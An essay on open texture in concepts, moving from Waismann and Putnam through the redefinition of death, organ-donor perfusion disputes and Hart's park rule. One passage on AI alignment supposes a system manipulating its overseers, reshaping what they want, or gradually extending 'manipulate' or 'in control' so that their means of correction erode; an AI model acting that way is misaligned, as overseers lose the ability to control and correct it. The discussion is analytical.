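# Whether everyday concepts still apply at superhuman capability and in novel situations

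## Open texture and the problem of unforeseen cases

People learn words such as "dead", "honest" and "consent" from the situations they meet, and can usually apply them without a definition. Occasionally a situation arises that nobody had in mind. When one woman supplies an egg, another carries the pregnancy and a third brings up the child, people who have used the word "mother" all their lives disagree about who the mother is. Philosophers call this feature of words open texture, meaning that almost any empirical concept may meet an unforeseen case that its existing use does not settle. Doctors and judges have faced such cases for decades. Open texture now concerns artificial intelligence (AI) researchers too, because developers describe the behaviour they want from AI systems in ordinary words, and those systems may enter situations and reach abilities that no speaker of the language has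 ever had to deal with.

Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, introduced the idea of open texture in *Verifiability*, a 1945 symposium paper. He was arguing against verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a statement lies in how one would check it against experience. His example is the statement that there is a cat next door. He can check it by going into the next room, seeing the animal, patting it and getting it to purr. But if the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, past usage would not settle whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody has ever needed a word for such a thing.

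According to Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, Waismann concluded that we can never completely verify an empirical statement because the definitions of its words are incomplete. One can always add a further detail to the description of a real thing, and that detail may make it unclear whether a word applies. Even the spectral lines that seem to define gold exactly might not settle whether a substance was gold if it looked like gold and passed all the chemical tests but gave off a new sort of radiation. People had defined gold precisely enough to tell it from other metals, which was all they needed, and had not considered other possibilities. Waismann exempted logic and mathematics, where, for example, the rule that generates the natural numbers covers every one of them, including those nobody has ever written down.

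*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines open texture in a way that no longer depends on verification. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the facts outside language determine whether P applies to *a*.

### Why sharper rules do not help

Vagueness, unlike open texture, is uncertainty about borderline cases of a familiar kind, such as how few hairs make a man bald. Waismann's examples were "heap" and "pink". A sharper rule removes this uncertainty. If everyone agrees to call a man tall when he is at least 1.835 metres, the figure Shapiro and Roberts use, nobody need argue about men of middling height. The rule works because everyone already knew which cases were doubtful. With open texture nobody knows that, so there is no obvious place to add a rule. Lawmakers who replace the loose word "home"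 with "domicile" and define it by statute settle the disputes they have in mind but can still face disputes they did not foresee, a problem that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later made famous.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn, whom Shapiro and Roberts quote, uses "mother" to show the difference between vagueness and open texture. The word is not vague, since hardly anyone hesitates over it in ordinary life. Its application became unsettled only when technology allowed one woman to produce the ovum and another to carry the foetus. Shapiro and Roberts explain that speakers had presupposed, adoption and stepmothers aside, that the same woman did both and then reared the child, so they never had to say which of these made her the mother. They add that not every case of open texture rests on a presupposition like this, though "cat" seems to, since people assume that cats stay roughly cat-sized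 and do not come back to life.

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate semantic points from epistemic ones, that is, cases where there is nothing to know from cases where somebody does not know it. Waismann's cat story does mix them. More evidence might help when he wonders whether he can be certain that he has a cat, even after patting it and hearing it purr, but he may already have all the evidence there is when he wonders what to call the animal if it grew gigantic. His general argument risks the same confusion. Margalit (1979), in *Open Texture*, summarises it as the claim that no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because people cannot envisage all those situations. But a failure to imagine a case does not show that the rules leave it open, since the rule for even numbers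 settles many cases that nobody has imagined.

The objection probably applies more to Waismann's wording than to his idea. Shapiro and Roberts also warn against relying on his talk of certainty, and their definition doesn't mention what anyone knows. Ben-Yami goes further and recommends returning to Ludwig Wittgenstein, from whom Waismann took a key example, partly because Waismann seems to think that only definitions can draw boundaries. Whoever is right, the distinction between ignorance and an open concept matters in practice, because more research is the remedy for the first but not the second.

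### Is there a fact about the new case?

Suppose that zoologists have measured everything about the gigantic animal next door. On Waismann's view, there is still no fact about whether it is a cat, because the concept is indeterminate in this case. Shapiro and Roberts distinguish precise words, which have a settled application in every conceivable situation, from clear words, which speakers can apply in the situations where they actually use them. Precise words are very rare outside mathematics, and clear ones are enough for conversation.

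Some philosophers won't accept even that much indeterminacy. *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* (Jackman, 2020) cites Gottlob Frege, who thought that a concept without a sharp boundary was not really a concept. It also cites Timothy Williamson, who argues that how people have used a word does fix a complete boundary, but in a way too chaotic for anyone to survey. If Williamson is right, there is a fact about whether the giant cat is a cat, but that fact is not much use to the person who has to decide what to do with the animal.

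Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave a more helpful account of how there can be a fact about whether a word applies in an unforeseen case. The members of a natural kind, such as water or gold, share an underlying nature that science can discover, and this nature settles whether the word applies. Putnam (1973) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff called "water" looks and behaves like ours but is a different compound, XYZ. He then moves the story back to about 1750, when speakers on Earth did not know what water consisted of. According to course notes from the University of Washington, the word on Earth already referred to H₂O, although no one there could have told the two liquids apart. Speakers need not foresee the puzzling sample, because they have in effect agreed that its structure determines whether the word applies. Another attraction of the account, according to the encyclopedia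 article *Natural Kinds*, is that scientists can go on talking about the same electrons even when their theory of electrons changes massively.

Shapiro and Roberts, who neither accept nor reject the theory, ask what makes a word a natural-kind word and whose intention counts. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges, and neither group is mistaken. Even gold, the standard example, is less clear-cut than it seems. Platinum also passed the old tests for gold, such as malleability. Chemists learned to separate the two in the eighteenth century, when platinum was still a tiny part of the supposed gold supply, so they treated it as something people had mistaken for gold. Large South African deposits were found only in the 1920s. If that platinum had entered circulation before modern chemistry, Jackman suggests, people might now count both metals as types of gold,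 just as nephrite and jadeite are both types of jade. It is also hard to see what hidden structure could determine what counts as "consent" or "honest" in the way that H₂O determines what counts as water.

The word's users then have to settle the matter themselves. They can rule the new case in or out, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". One fairly disciplined method is to seek what the moral philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the state reached by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Somebody might start from the principle that a child's mother is the woman who gave birth to it, but judge that a particular egg donor is the mother of the child she is raising. They would then revise the principle or the judgement and test the result on further cases.

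Users can also redefine a word. Before 1905, people took any two events to be either simultaneous or not. Einstein made simultaneity relative to a frame of reference, and Shapiro and Roberts note that physical theory drove him to it, rather than an unexpected observation such as a giant cat. Judges are the clearest example of people who must decide unsettled cases, because they cannot refuse to rule on the grounds that the law is indeterminate. Jackman compares the judge's commitment to a husband's promise to bring home milk, since both are commitments to make something true rather than predictions that it will happen. He adds that people then treat the decision as what the law had meant all along.

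### The islanders and the aeroplane

If a word's users settle how it applies to new cases, the order in which they meet those cases can affect the result. *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) adapts a story that the philosopher Mark Wilson used to make this point in 1982. On an isolated island, all birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders have a word, "ave", and believe both that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. One of them, Edwin, sees an aeroplane high overhead. It flies, so he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that some aves are not alive. If he instead first comes across the aeroplane on the ground, he does not call it an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that aves are not the only things that fly. In both versions Edwin thinks he has corrected a false belief about aves, and he does not think he has changed what the word means.

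By the time his two beliefs conflict, Edwin has already classed the aeroplane as one of the aves or not, and he gives up whichever belief disagrees with that classification. In each version he ends with a consistent set of beliefs, which Jackman calls an equilibrium, and the earlier usage was compatible with both. This is awkward for reflective equilibrium, because two people who start out alike can adjust their principles and judgements without error and still reach different conclusions if they meet the cases in a different order.

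Jackman also gives a real example from zoology. Naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a zebra in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking one in what is now Zimbabwe. They discovered only afterwards that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, "Grant's zebra" would probably have come to cover the whole species.

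Philosophers disagree about what follows from such cases. Jackman holds that later use helps to fix what earlier speakers meant, so in each version Edwin is right about what he had meant all along. Wilson instead limits the evidence about what a word covers to what one could reasonably extrapolate from the community's practice at the time. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* argues against Jackman. In its retelling, the grounded aeroplane has crashed, and Edwin at first takes it for a house. The paper argues that Edwin can think his understanding of "ave" is constant only if he already holds some deeper belief about aves that allows for events that have not happened, and that nobody has explained how he could hold one. It also questions the story itself, since Edwin might well stop calling the landed machine an ave once he had inspected it.

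That last doubt is fair, since nobody has tried the experiment on islanders. But the lesson about order does not depend on Jackman's theory of meaning. Even if he is right, Edwin would have felt just as sure had he made the opposite choice. So even if extending a word to a new case feels obvious, that feeling is poor evidence that the old concept required it.

W. V. Quine was suspicious of appeals to the meanings of words in strange cases. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, quotes his criticism of thought experiments about personal identity. Quine wrote that looking for what sameness of person logically requires in unprecedented circumstances credits words with a "logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". Parfit's own thought experiment involves a machine that records every cell of a traveller's body, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Parfit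 replies that Quine's criticism might be justified if people had no reaction to such cases, but the cases arouse strong beliefs about ourselves, not about our words.

This seems right, but a strong reaction shows what somebody believes about survival, not that the meaning of "same person" already settled the case. Parfit argues that some of these beliefs are false. He also argues that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, even when the replica is plainly somebody else. This second claim may be more useful for unforeseen cases generally, because one can sometimes work out what matters in a new case without deciding whether the word applies.

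### Unfamiliar cases for machines

Machine-learning systems face a version of the same difficulty. Such a system learns from a collection of examples, and engineers call the statistical pattern behind those examples a distribution. A case is out of distribution when it is unlike the cases from which a person or a machine learned a concept. For example, a program that learned to recognise cows from photographs of cows in green fields may well fail when given a photograph of a cow on a beach. The program resembles Edwin before the aeroplane arrived, because cow and field had always come together in its examples and nothing in them showed which of the two mattered. But the beach photograph has a right answer that any child could give, so a case can be out of distribution without falling into a gap of open texture. Some AI safety researchers discuss a wider form of this problem under the name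 model splintering. People have similar limits, since everyone who ever learned the word "persuade" learned it among speakers of roughly human ability.

Writing down everything an AI system ought to value seems hopeless to many researchers, so some pursue narrower goals, such as intent alignment and corrigibility. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what the people it serves want. It can still blunder, as a well-meaning assistant might book the wrong flight. A system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown and to keep its overseers informed and in control, without manipulating them. Both goals appeal to researchers because they seem to make other mistakes repairable. If the designers got fairness slightly wrong, people who are still in control can notice and fix it.

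But the words in those definitions can themselves be hard to apply. Suppose a system talks to its overseers every day, and they have a working off switch that they never want to use. They are presumably in control if the system has been informing them, but the switch gives them very little control if it has been manipulating them, so somebody has to say where informing stops and manipulating starts. The same question arises for intent alignment because of the word "want". A system able to change what people want could bring their wishes into line with its conduct, and ruling that out requires a view about which ways of influencing a person are acceptable. One natural safeguard is to ask people first, but this relies on the concept of consent, and when an overseer approves a plan too complicated for her to follow, it is uncertain what she has agreed to.

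A mistake about one of these words is also harder to correct than a mistake about a cat. If a system extends "manipulate" or "in control" in a way its overseers would have rejected beforehand, the mistake affects their means of correcting any mistake. They also might not notice it if the usage shifted one case at a time and each step felt to them, as it did to Edwin, like going on as before.

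## Death after the ventilator

For most of history, nobody needed to say whether a person dies when the heart stops, when breathing stops or when the brain fails, because any one of these soon led to the others. The brain depends on the heart for oxygen, and if the heart stops abruptly, consciousness and the brain's electrical activity disappear within 30 seconds, according to the review *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*. Breathing then stops too, because the brainstem, at the base of the brain, drives the breathing muscles. If an injury destroys the brainstem first, the patient stops breathing, the blood runs short of oxygen, and the heart stops some minutes later. Checking for a pulse was therefore usually enough to tell whether someone had died.

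The mechanical ventilator, which came into wide hospital use in the 1950s, interrupted this sequence. It pushes air into the lungs whether or not the brainstem is working. The heart generates its own rhythm and needs only oxygen, so it can keep beating in a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working. In 1959 two French physicians, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described 23 patients in this condition, which they called *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. The patients were warm and had a pulse, but they could not breathe unaided and did not wake.

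Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, points out that such patients counted as dead if judged by their breathing and brain activity, but alive if judged by their hearts. Doctors therefore did not know whether switching off the machine would end a life. Hopster and Löhr, two philosophers of technology, would class this as a conceptual overlap, in which two concepts that should exclude each other both seem to fit. They distinguish it from a gap, where no existing concept fits, and from a misalignment, where a concept no longer agrees with what people value. Philip Nickel, a colleague of Hopster and Löhr, argues that new technology can do harm just by leaving people unsure what they owe one another, and the ventilator is one of his main examples.

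### The Harvard committee and the Act

The most influential revision of the criteria for death was *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, whose members were ten physicians, a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian. It proposed irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death" and gave two reasons for needing one. First, comatose patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and they occupied beds that others needed. Second, obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation. Surgeons had carried out the first human heart transplant only eight months earlier, and a heart is far more useful for transplantation if it has not stopped for long.

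How much the second reason mattered is disputed. De Georgia argues in *History of brain death as death* that transplantation benefited from the new definition but was not the main reason for it, and that doctors would have needed some answer for ventilated patients anyway. That is plausible, since Mollaret and Goulon were writing well before the first heart transplant, but the committee did mention organs on the first page of its report.

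Its tests were simple enough to do at a bedside. The patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no movement, no effort to breathe, including during three minutes off the respirator, and no reflexes. A flat electroencephalogram, the recording of the brain's electrical activity, was valuable confirmation. Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out a body temperature below 32.2°C and drugs such as barbiturates, either of which can imitate the condition. The committee wrote that the heartbeat had been a "sufficiently accurate" criterion for earlier doctors, when the brain always died a few minutes after the heart stopped.

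The committee also told doctors to declare death before turning off the respirator. This order was meant to protect doctors legally, since otherwise they would be turning off the respirator of someone who was still alive under the law. The committee advised that no doctor involved in a later transplant should take part in the declaration.

Until then, courts had treated the old definition as settled. After a car accident in Arkansas in 1957, a husband was dead at the scene and his wife lay in a coma for 17 days before she died. A petitioner argued that both had died in the crash because they had lost the power to will at the same instant, and offered to prove this with modern medical science. The state's supreme court refused to hear the evidence, holding that someone who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead. Ten years later the Harvard committee argued that no new statute should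 be necessary, because the law left the question of death to physicians and physicians were ready to change their criteria. The legal meaning of death could therefore change without new legislation.

During the 1970s various states wrote their own legal definitions of death. In 1980 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states to adopt, produced the Uniform Determination of Death Act. It worked with the national associations of lawyers and doctors and with a presidential commission on medical ethics (Bernat, 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). Under the Act a person is dead after either the irreversible cessation of circulation and breathing or the "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem". Doctors must use accepted medical standards to decide which has happened. Most states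 adopted this text or something close to it.

The drafters saw the two criteria as two ways of detecting one event, even though the word "or" seems to create two kinds of death. They believed that the brain keeps the body working as a whole, so that once it fails the rest of the organism soon follows. The Act also let surgeons remove hearts that were still beating without breaking the dead donor rule, which says that surgeons may take vital organs only from people who have already died.

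### Jahi McMath

In December 2013 Jahi McMath, a thirteen-year-old from Oakland, California, bled heavily after throat surgery and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but three days after the operation they declared her brain-dead. A court-appointed neurologist agreed, and the judge upheld the finding. Her family saw a warm girl with a heartbeat and refused to accept that she was dead. In January 2014 they took her to New Jersey, where the law forbids doctors to declare death by brain criteria if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. California had issued a death certificate, so she was legally dead there while nurses in New Jersey cared for her as a living patient. She grew and went through puberty. In June 2018 she died of bleeding linked to liver failure, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

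Alan Shewmon, a neurologist who studied her records and her family's videos, came to believe that she had sometimes moved in response to commands. Other neurologists doubted it. If he was right, the diagnosis was wrong because the tests had missed a living brain. But if the diagnosis was correct, the body of a girl with a dead brain had lived for more than four years and matured, which the theory behind the Act gave no reason to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* separates the question of what death is from the question of how to tell that it has occurred, and the McMath case raised both.

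By 1998, Shewmon had already collected about 175 other cases in which the body survived for at least a week after brain death. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on a history of the Act published in late 2025, states that the original premise was scientifically incorrect because biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis.

Her puberty also exposed a mismatch between the law and the bedside tests. Puberty normally depends on hormones controlled by the hypothalamus, a part of the brain. The Act requires that *all* functions of the brain have ceased, but according to an essay in Scientific American, no country requires doctors to check whether the hypothalamus and pituitary gland still secrete hormones. A patient can therefore pass every standard test for brain death without meeting the Act's literal requirement.

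### Pig brains four hours after slaughter

Both of the Act's criteria contain the word "irreversible", and what counts as irreversible depends partly on what people can reverse. Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, tested how much a brain can recover. They isolated the brains of pigs slaughtered for food and, four hours after death, connected the arteries to BrainEx, a system of pumps and filters that circulated a blood substitute at body temperature, in pulses like a heartbeat, for six hours. They used about 300 brains to develop the method and reported results from 32. For comparison, they pumped a plain control fluid through some other brains, left some without circulation for the full ten hours, and examined others one hour after death.

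The fluid reached the smallest vessels. The vessels widened in response to a drug, immune cells reacted to a bacterial toxin, and the brains consumed oxygen and glucose. Individual neurons in slices cut from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, still fired in response to an electric current. The brains given the control fluid swelled and fell apart.

Organised electrical activity across the whole brain, of the kind that accompanies awareness, did not return, and the recording stayed flat throughout. This is weaker evidence than it seems that such activity could not return, because the fluid contained drugs that suppress neurons. The team tested the slices only after these drugs had washed out. Vrselja and colleagues did not want awareness to return, and kept anaesthetics at hand in case a signal appeared. They say nobody yet knows whether a longer run could restore this activity.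 A later paper, *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, describes isolated brains perfused with a fluid based on whole blood, in some cases after 30 to 240 minutes without circulation, and reports that a liver in the circuit helped to protect the brain's electrical activity.

None of this means that the pigs were alive again, because a brain can have living cells without working. Cells can also survive after a person dies. *Clarifying the paradigm for the ethics of donation and transplantation* mentions that laboratories have grown skin cells taken more than 24 hours after death. But BrainEx does undermine the old belief that the brain cannot recover after a few minutes without blood. That matters most for patients whom doctors declare dead because the heart has stopped, since they do so within minutes.

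### Restarting the circulation of a dead donor

About half of all organ donors in the United States now die after doctors withdraw life support because there is no hope of a meaningful recovery, according to AOPO, the association of organ recovery organisations. The heart stops, and after a short wait doctors declare death. By then the organs are already deteriorating. In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons attach a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood back through the donor's body. One version supplies only the abdominal organs, while the other also supplies the chest, and the heart starts beating again inside the donor.

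In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects that death by the circulatory criterion means nobody is going to restore circulation, but the surgeons then restore it. She says they are "taking organs from people who are no longer dead".

Defenders reply that the brain matters most. Surgeons block the arteries to the head before starting the pump, so blood never returns to the brain. *cDCDD and Heart Procurement*, an account of the French debate, explains the distinction this reply depends on. A loss of brain function is *irreversible* if no intervention could undo it, and *permanent* if it will not undo itself and nobody is going to intervene. Minutes after the heart stops, the loss may well be permanent but not irreversible. Turan (2025), in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion*, examines these terms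 and concludes that the procedure is required wherever it is affordable and technically possible.

The reply works only if one accepts a weaker sense of "irreversible" than the Act seems to require, since on the defenders' account the donor stays dead partly because the surgeons keep blood away from the brain. Ordinary practice already includes a milder form of this. Nobody tries to revive a patient who has refused resuscitation, and doctors declare that patient dead within minutes too. But those doctors do nothing to the patient's circulation, while the surgeons restart the donor's and take steps to keep it from the brain.

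Countries have reached different conclusions. *Heart Transplantation and Donation After Circulatory Death in Children* reports that Britain halted the chest version in 2020 on ethical grounds, while Spain and the United States practise it. *The bucharest international (ESOT) consensus on controlled donation*, a European statement from 2026, accepts perfusion under the dead donor rule, provided surgeons reliably keep blood from reaching the brain.

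In November 2025, OPTN, the US transplant network, told its members in *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) of verified but extremely rare cases in which blood had still reached the brain. It listed unusual anatomy and failed clamps among the possible causes, and asked surgeons to cut the arteries above the clamp as well, so that any stray blood drains away. HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) added that teams must not give paralysing drugs, which could hide a movement or a breath, and that a donor who shows signs of life after being declared dead must go straight back to the care of the original medical team.

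On 6 November 2026 the network's board approved the first national rules for the procedure, which take effect on 6 December. According to NPR, Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to the government, doubts that the rules add much protection, since most surgeons already clamp and vent the arteries. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the responsible federal agency, maintains that the procedure is safe if done properly and points to the shortage of organs. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 12 die each day. The rules specify how surgeons should keep blood from reaching the brain, but they do not settle whether a donor whose heart is beating again is dead.

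### The Act that nobody could rewrite

The Uniform Law Commission had meanwhile tried to update the statute. It appointed a drafting committee in 2021 and invited more than a hundred experts to take part. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists the questions the committee faced, including whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent" and what to do about the hormones. One draft would have brought the law into line with what doctors test by requiring permanent coma, a permanent inability to breathe unaided and the permanent loss of brainstem reflexes.

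In a joint submission, the National Catholic Bioethics Center and the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops objected that the draft replaced whole-brain death with partial brain death, and asked the commission to keep the existing wording (NCBC and USCCB, 2023). But that wording describes a condition that doctors do not fully check for, so keeping it preserved the mismatch between the law and medical practice. Changing it meant admitting openly that some of the brain may still be working in a patient who is legally dead.

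In September 2023 the committee stopped work because its members thought views about death had become too diverse for many states to adopt any new text. An email quoted by Heartland Daily News said "we will continue to hope mid-level principles will become apparent", presumably meaning rules that people could share while disagreeing about what death is. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024), by Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who led the committee, confirmed the pause, and the 1980 wording remains the model.

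### Discovery or decision

On one reading of this history, doctors discovered what death had been all along. Patients with no brain function are already dead, and the ventilator only makes them look alive. Nair-Collins (2017) and a co-author describe this as the established view in medicine, and reject it. The view treats death much as Putnam treated water, as something with an underlying nature that determines whether the word applies in a new case, whatever earlier speakers believed. It therefore needs an account of what that nature is. The drafters of the Act thought it was the loss of the body's integration, but the bodies that lived on for years are strong evidence against this.

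On the other reading, doctors faced a case that the old concept left open and chose how to extend it. The Harvard committee called its criterion new and justified it by the needs of hospitals and of people waiting for organs. National rules also differ in ways that are easier to explain as choices. Under American law, brain death means death of the entire brain, whereas India certifies death of the brainstem. Mehta reports in *Centre Asks States To Ensure Uniform Brain Stem Death Certification Guidelines* that four doctors must sign the Indian certification after two sets of tests six hours apart. Even some defenders of brain death, such as McGee, Gardiner and Jansen (2023) in *A New Defense of Brain Death as the Death of the Human Organism*, accept that medicine has slightly redefined death, though they argue that it was entitled to.

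The second reading seems closer to the truth, though doctors did discover that patients who meet the criteria do not wake up or breathe again, which was true whatever the committee decided. Calling the condition death was a further step. It was a reasonable one, because people use the word to mark the time for stopping treatment, burying the body, passing on property and beginning to mourn, and most of these seem appropriate for a patient who will never be conscious again. Hopster and Löhr argue that when technology disrupts a concept, people mostly try to preserve its function and seldom try to improve it. The committee did much the same when it kept one word and one moment of death but changed the signs by which doctors recognise it.

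*'Death' is Like 'Health'* argues that no single theory of either concept can serve every purpose people have for it. Taking out a beating heart requires more assurance than switching off a machine, and a family may reasonably want a different standard for mourning than a surgeon wants for operating. Halsband argues that philosophers overrate what a new concept can achieve by itself, since it guides people only if it fits their moral views. She recommends reflective equilibrium to reconcile the two. Some bioethicists would go further and drop the dead donor rule, asking instead whether the donor agreed and can still be harmed. That would avoid the argument over what "death" means, but it would also require telling the public that surgeons take hearts from people who may not be dead.

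### Time, visible patients and the right to decide

Even a partial repair took about thirty years, from the first ventilated patients to the Act. Hospitals could wait because the patients came a few at a time and the doctors' uncertainty, though painful, did not stop them from caring for the next one. The patients were also easy to observe. Doctors could repeat the tests a day later, a family could go to court, and Morgan could notice that something had gone wrong during a perfusion and tell the authorities. If the donors had been out of sight, the mistake might have continued for a long time.

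The answer also had to come from somebody others would accept. Courts were used to deferring to physicians about death. Pope Pius XII had made this easier in 1957 by saying that the Church was not competent to determine the moment of death, and the Harvard committee took care to cite him. Legislatures could then make the doctors' answer law.

That deference has since weakened. In 2026 the parents of Annelise Camp, a two-year-old involved in a drowning incident near Houston, sued to stop Texas Children's Hospital from testing whether she was brain-dead. A state legislator who took up their cause told reporters, "This is not settled science." Ma (2026), in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right...*, notes that most such disputes begin after the diagnosis. A family that can refuse the test can prevent the diagnosis.

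## "No vehicles in the park" and rules written for AI systems

The lawmakers who redefined death already knew of patients who made a new definition necessary, but rules are usually written before the cases they have to decide. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, showed how this affects the law with the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes.

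Hart thought that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning", made up of standard cases that nobody doubts, because otherwise people could not use rules to communicate. Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. A bicycle, for example, carries a person on wheels but has no engine. The words alone do not decide these cases, so a judge has to. Hart did not think this made the law as a whole uncertain. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he accused the legal realists, who stressed how much freedom judges have, of exaggerating how often statutes and precedents are unclear.

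Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, challenged the account of the core rather than the penumbra. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, while other citizens think it an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is as much a vehicle as any car, yet it seems obvious that the rule was never meant to cover it. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply even the clearest rule without knowing its purpose. On his view, we know that the rule bans ordinary cars only because we understand that cars endanger people in parks.

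Schauer (2008) explains that Fuller read Hart as saying that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core of a rule. Even if that was Hart's view, he could reply that the memorial does break the rule and that the town should make an exception for it. This reply separates what the rule covers from what anyone should do about it.

Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture", a phrase he took from Waismann, but his cases are much more ordinary. Waismann imagined a gigantic cat, while Hart considered things like bicycles, which anyone drafting a park rule could foresee. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, adds that Waismann described a strange thing and asked what to call it, while Hart started from a word in a rule and asked which things it covers. People lack a name for something only when it is extraordinary, but even a small departure from the standard case can make them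 doubt whether a rule applies. Zeifert considers the difference one of degree. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) argues that these are separate phenomena and attributes the confusion to translation. Waismann's German phrase means "porosity of concepts", but the English version left out the word "concepts", so lawyers felt free to apply the phrase to law in general.

Thornton seems right that much of Hart's penumbra is only vagueness, since one more sentence in the rule would settle the case of roller skates, but nobody drafting it in 1958 could have added one about delivery drones. A judge has to decide both cases, though, which may be why Hart saw no need to separate them.

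### How courts keep an old rule working

Courts in countries such as Britain and the United States follow earlier rulings, so a judge's decision about one doubtful case helps to settle the next. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) describe the philosopher John Horty's theory of how this works. On his account, a later court must respect how earlier courts ranked the reasons for and against applying the word "vehicle", but it need not consult a core meaning of the word.

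Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a vehicle because its motor makes it fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has thereby ranked danger above recreation, so the next court must ban a motorised scooter that is just as dangerous. It must allow a child's tricycle, since there is no reason to ban it. No court has yet weighed emergencies, so a court may decide either way about an ambulance, and its decision becomes part of the ranking for later cases.

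Heydari and Leowald infer that open texture shrinks as precedents accumulate. This is plausible for cases that resemble earlier ones, but an unforeseen case often involves an unforeseen reason, as the ambulance does. The order of cases can matter too, as it did for Edwin and the aeroplane. A court that first considered a police car on routine patrol might ban it, and so make it harder to allow an ambulance in the next case.

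American judges may also set aside wording that would lead to a result no reasonable person could endorse, and they may strike down a criminal law too vague to guide anyone. Government agencies turn loose statutes into detailed regulations, and a legislature can amend a rule that has worked badly. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) review these methods in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* and stress that higher courts also oversee how lower courts interpret the law. The park rule can be fairly crude because many people can correct it.

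Although a rule's purpose matters, there are arguments against judges consulting it in every case. Schauer has argued that following the text is faster and cheaper, and that judges who follow it may make fewer mistakes overall than judges who look for the best moral answer each time. People who disagree about what parks are for can also agree on the wording of a rule and plan around it.

### Whether people agree about ordinary words

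A court that relies on a word's ordinary meaning assumes that the word has one. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow everyday usage rather than botany. Psychologists have since tested how much people agree in their everyday use of words.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested whether people side with Hart or with Fuller. They first told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who had banned dogs after one annoyed customers by running about and barking. Nearly everyone said that a later customer with a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 90% said the same of a customer whose quiet dog could pass for a toy. But only 48% said that a guide dog broke the rule, 44% said that a stuffed dog did, and 27% said that a robot dog did.

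In a second study, 200 volunteers judged four rules, including the one about the park. Each rule came with cases that broke both its wording and its purpose, only one of them, or neither. If a homeowner bans shoes to keep the floors clean, someone in brand-new shoes breaks only the wording, and someone with muddy bare feet breaks only the purpose.

| What the person's action violated | Estimated share who said the rule was broken |
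|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | 93% |
| Wording only | 62% |
| Purpose only | 22% |
| Neither | 4% |

This favours Hart, and the respondents with legal training answered similarly. Oddly, the park rule was the exception. The researchers had used a toy car as an example of something that broke only the rule's wording, but most respondents apparently did not count it as a vehicle. Hart had listed toy cars among his doubtful cases.

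The other two studies give Fuller more support. The third study used 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message by voice when the law forbids sending texts while driving. Separate groups judged whether the person had broken the rule, had done what its wording forbade, or deserved moral blame. Across the cases, judgments about whether the rule was broken correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (0.61) as with judgments about the wording (0.55).

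The fourth study, with 364 people, returned to clear cases and varied the questions. When people were not asked whether the person was to blame, they rated violations of the wording and violations of the purpose almost equally, at 3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale. When they were also asked about blame, they rated violations of the wording higher, at 4.58 compared with 3.45 for violations of the purpose. Perhaps people who have already said that somebody behaved well feel free to add that he broke the rule. The same person may therefore reason like Fuller at first and like Hart once asked about blame separately.

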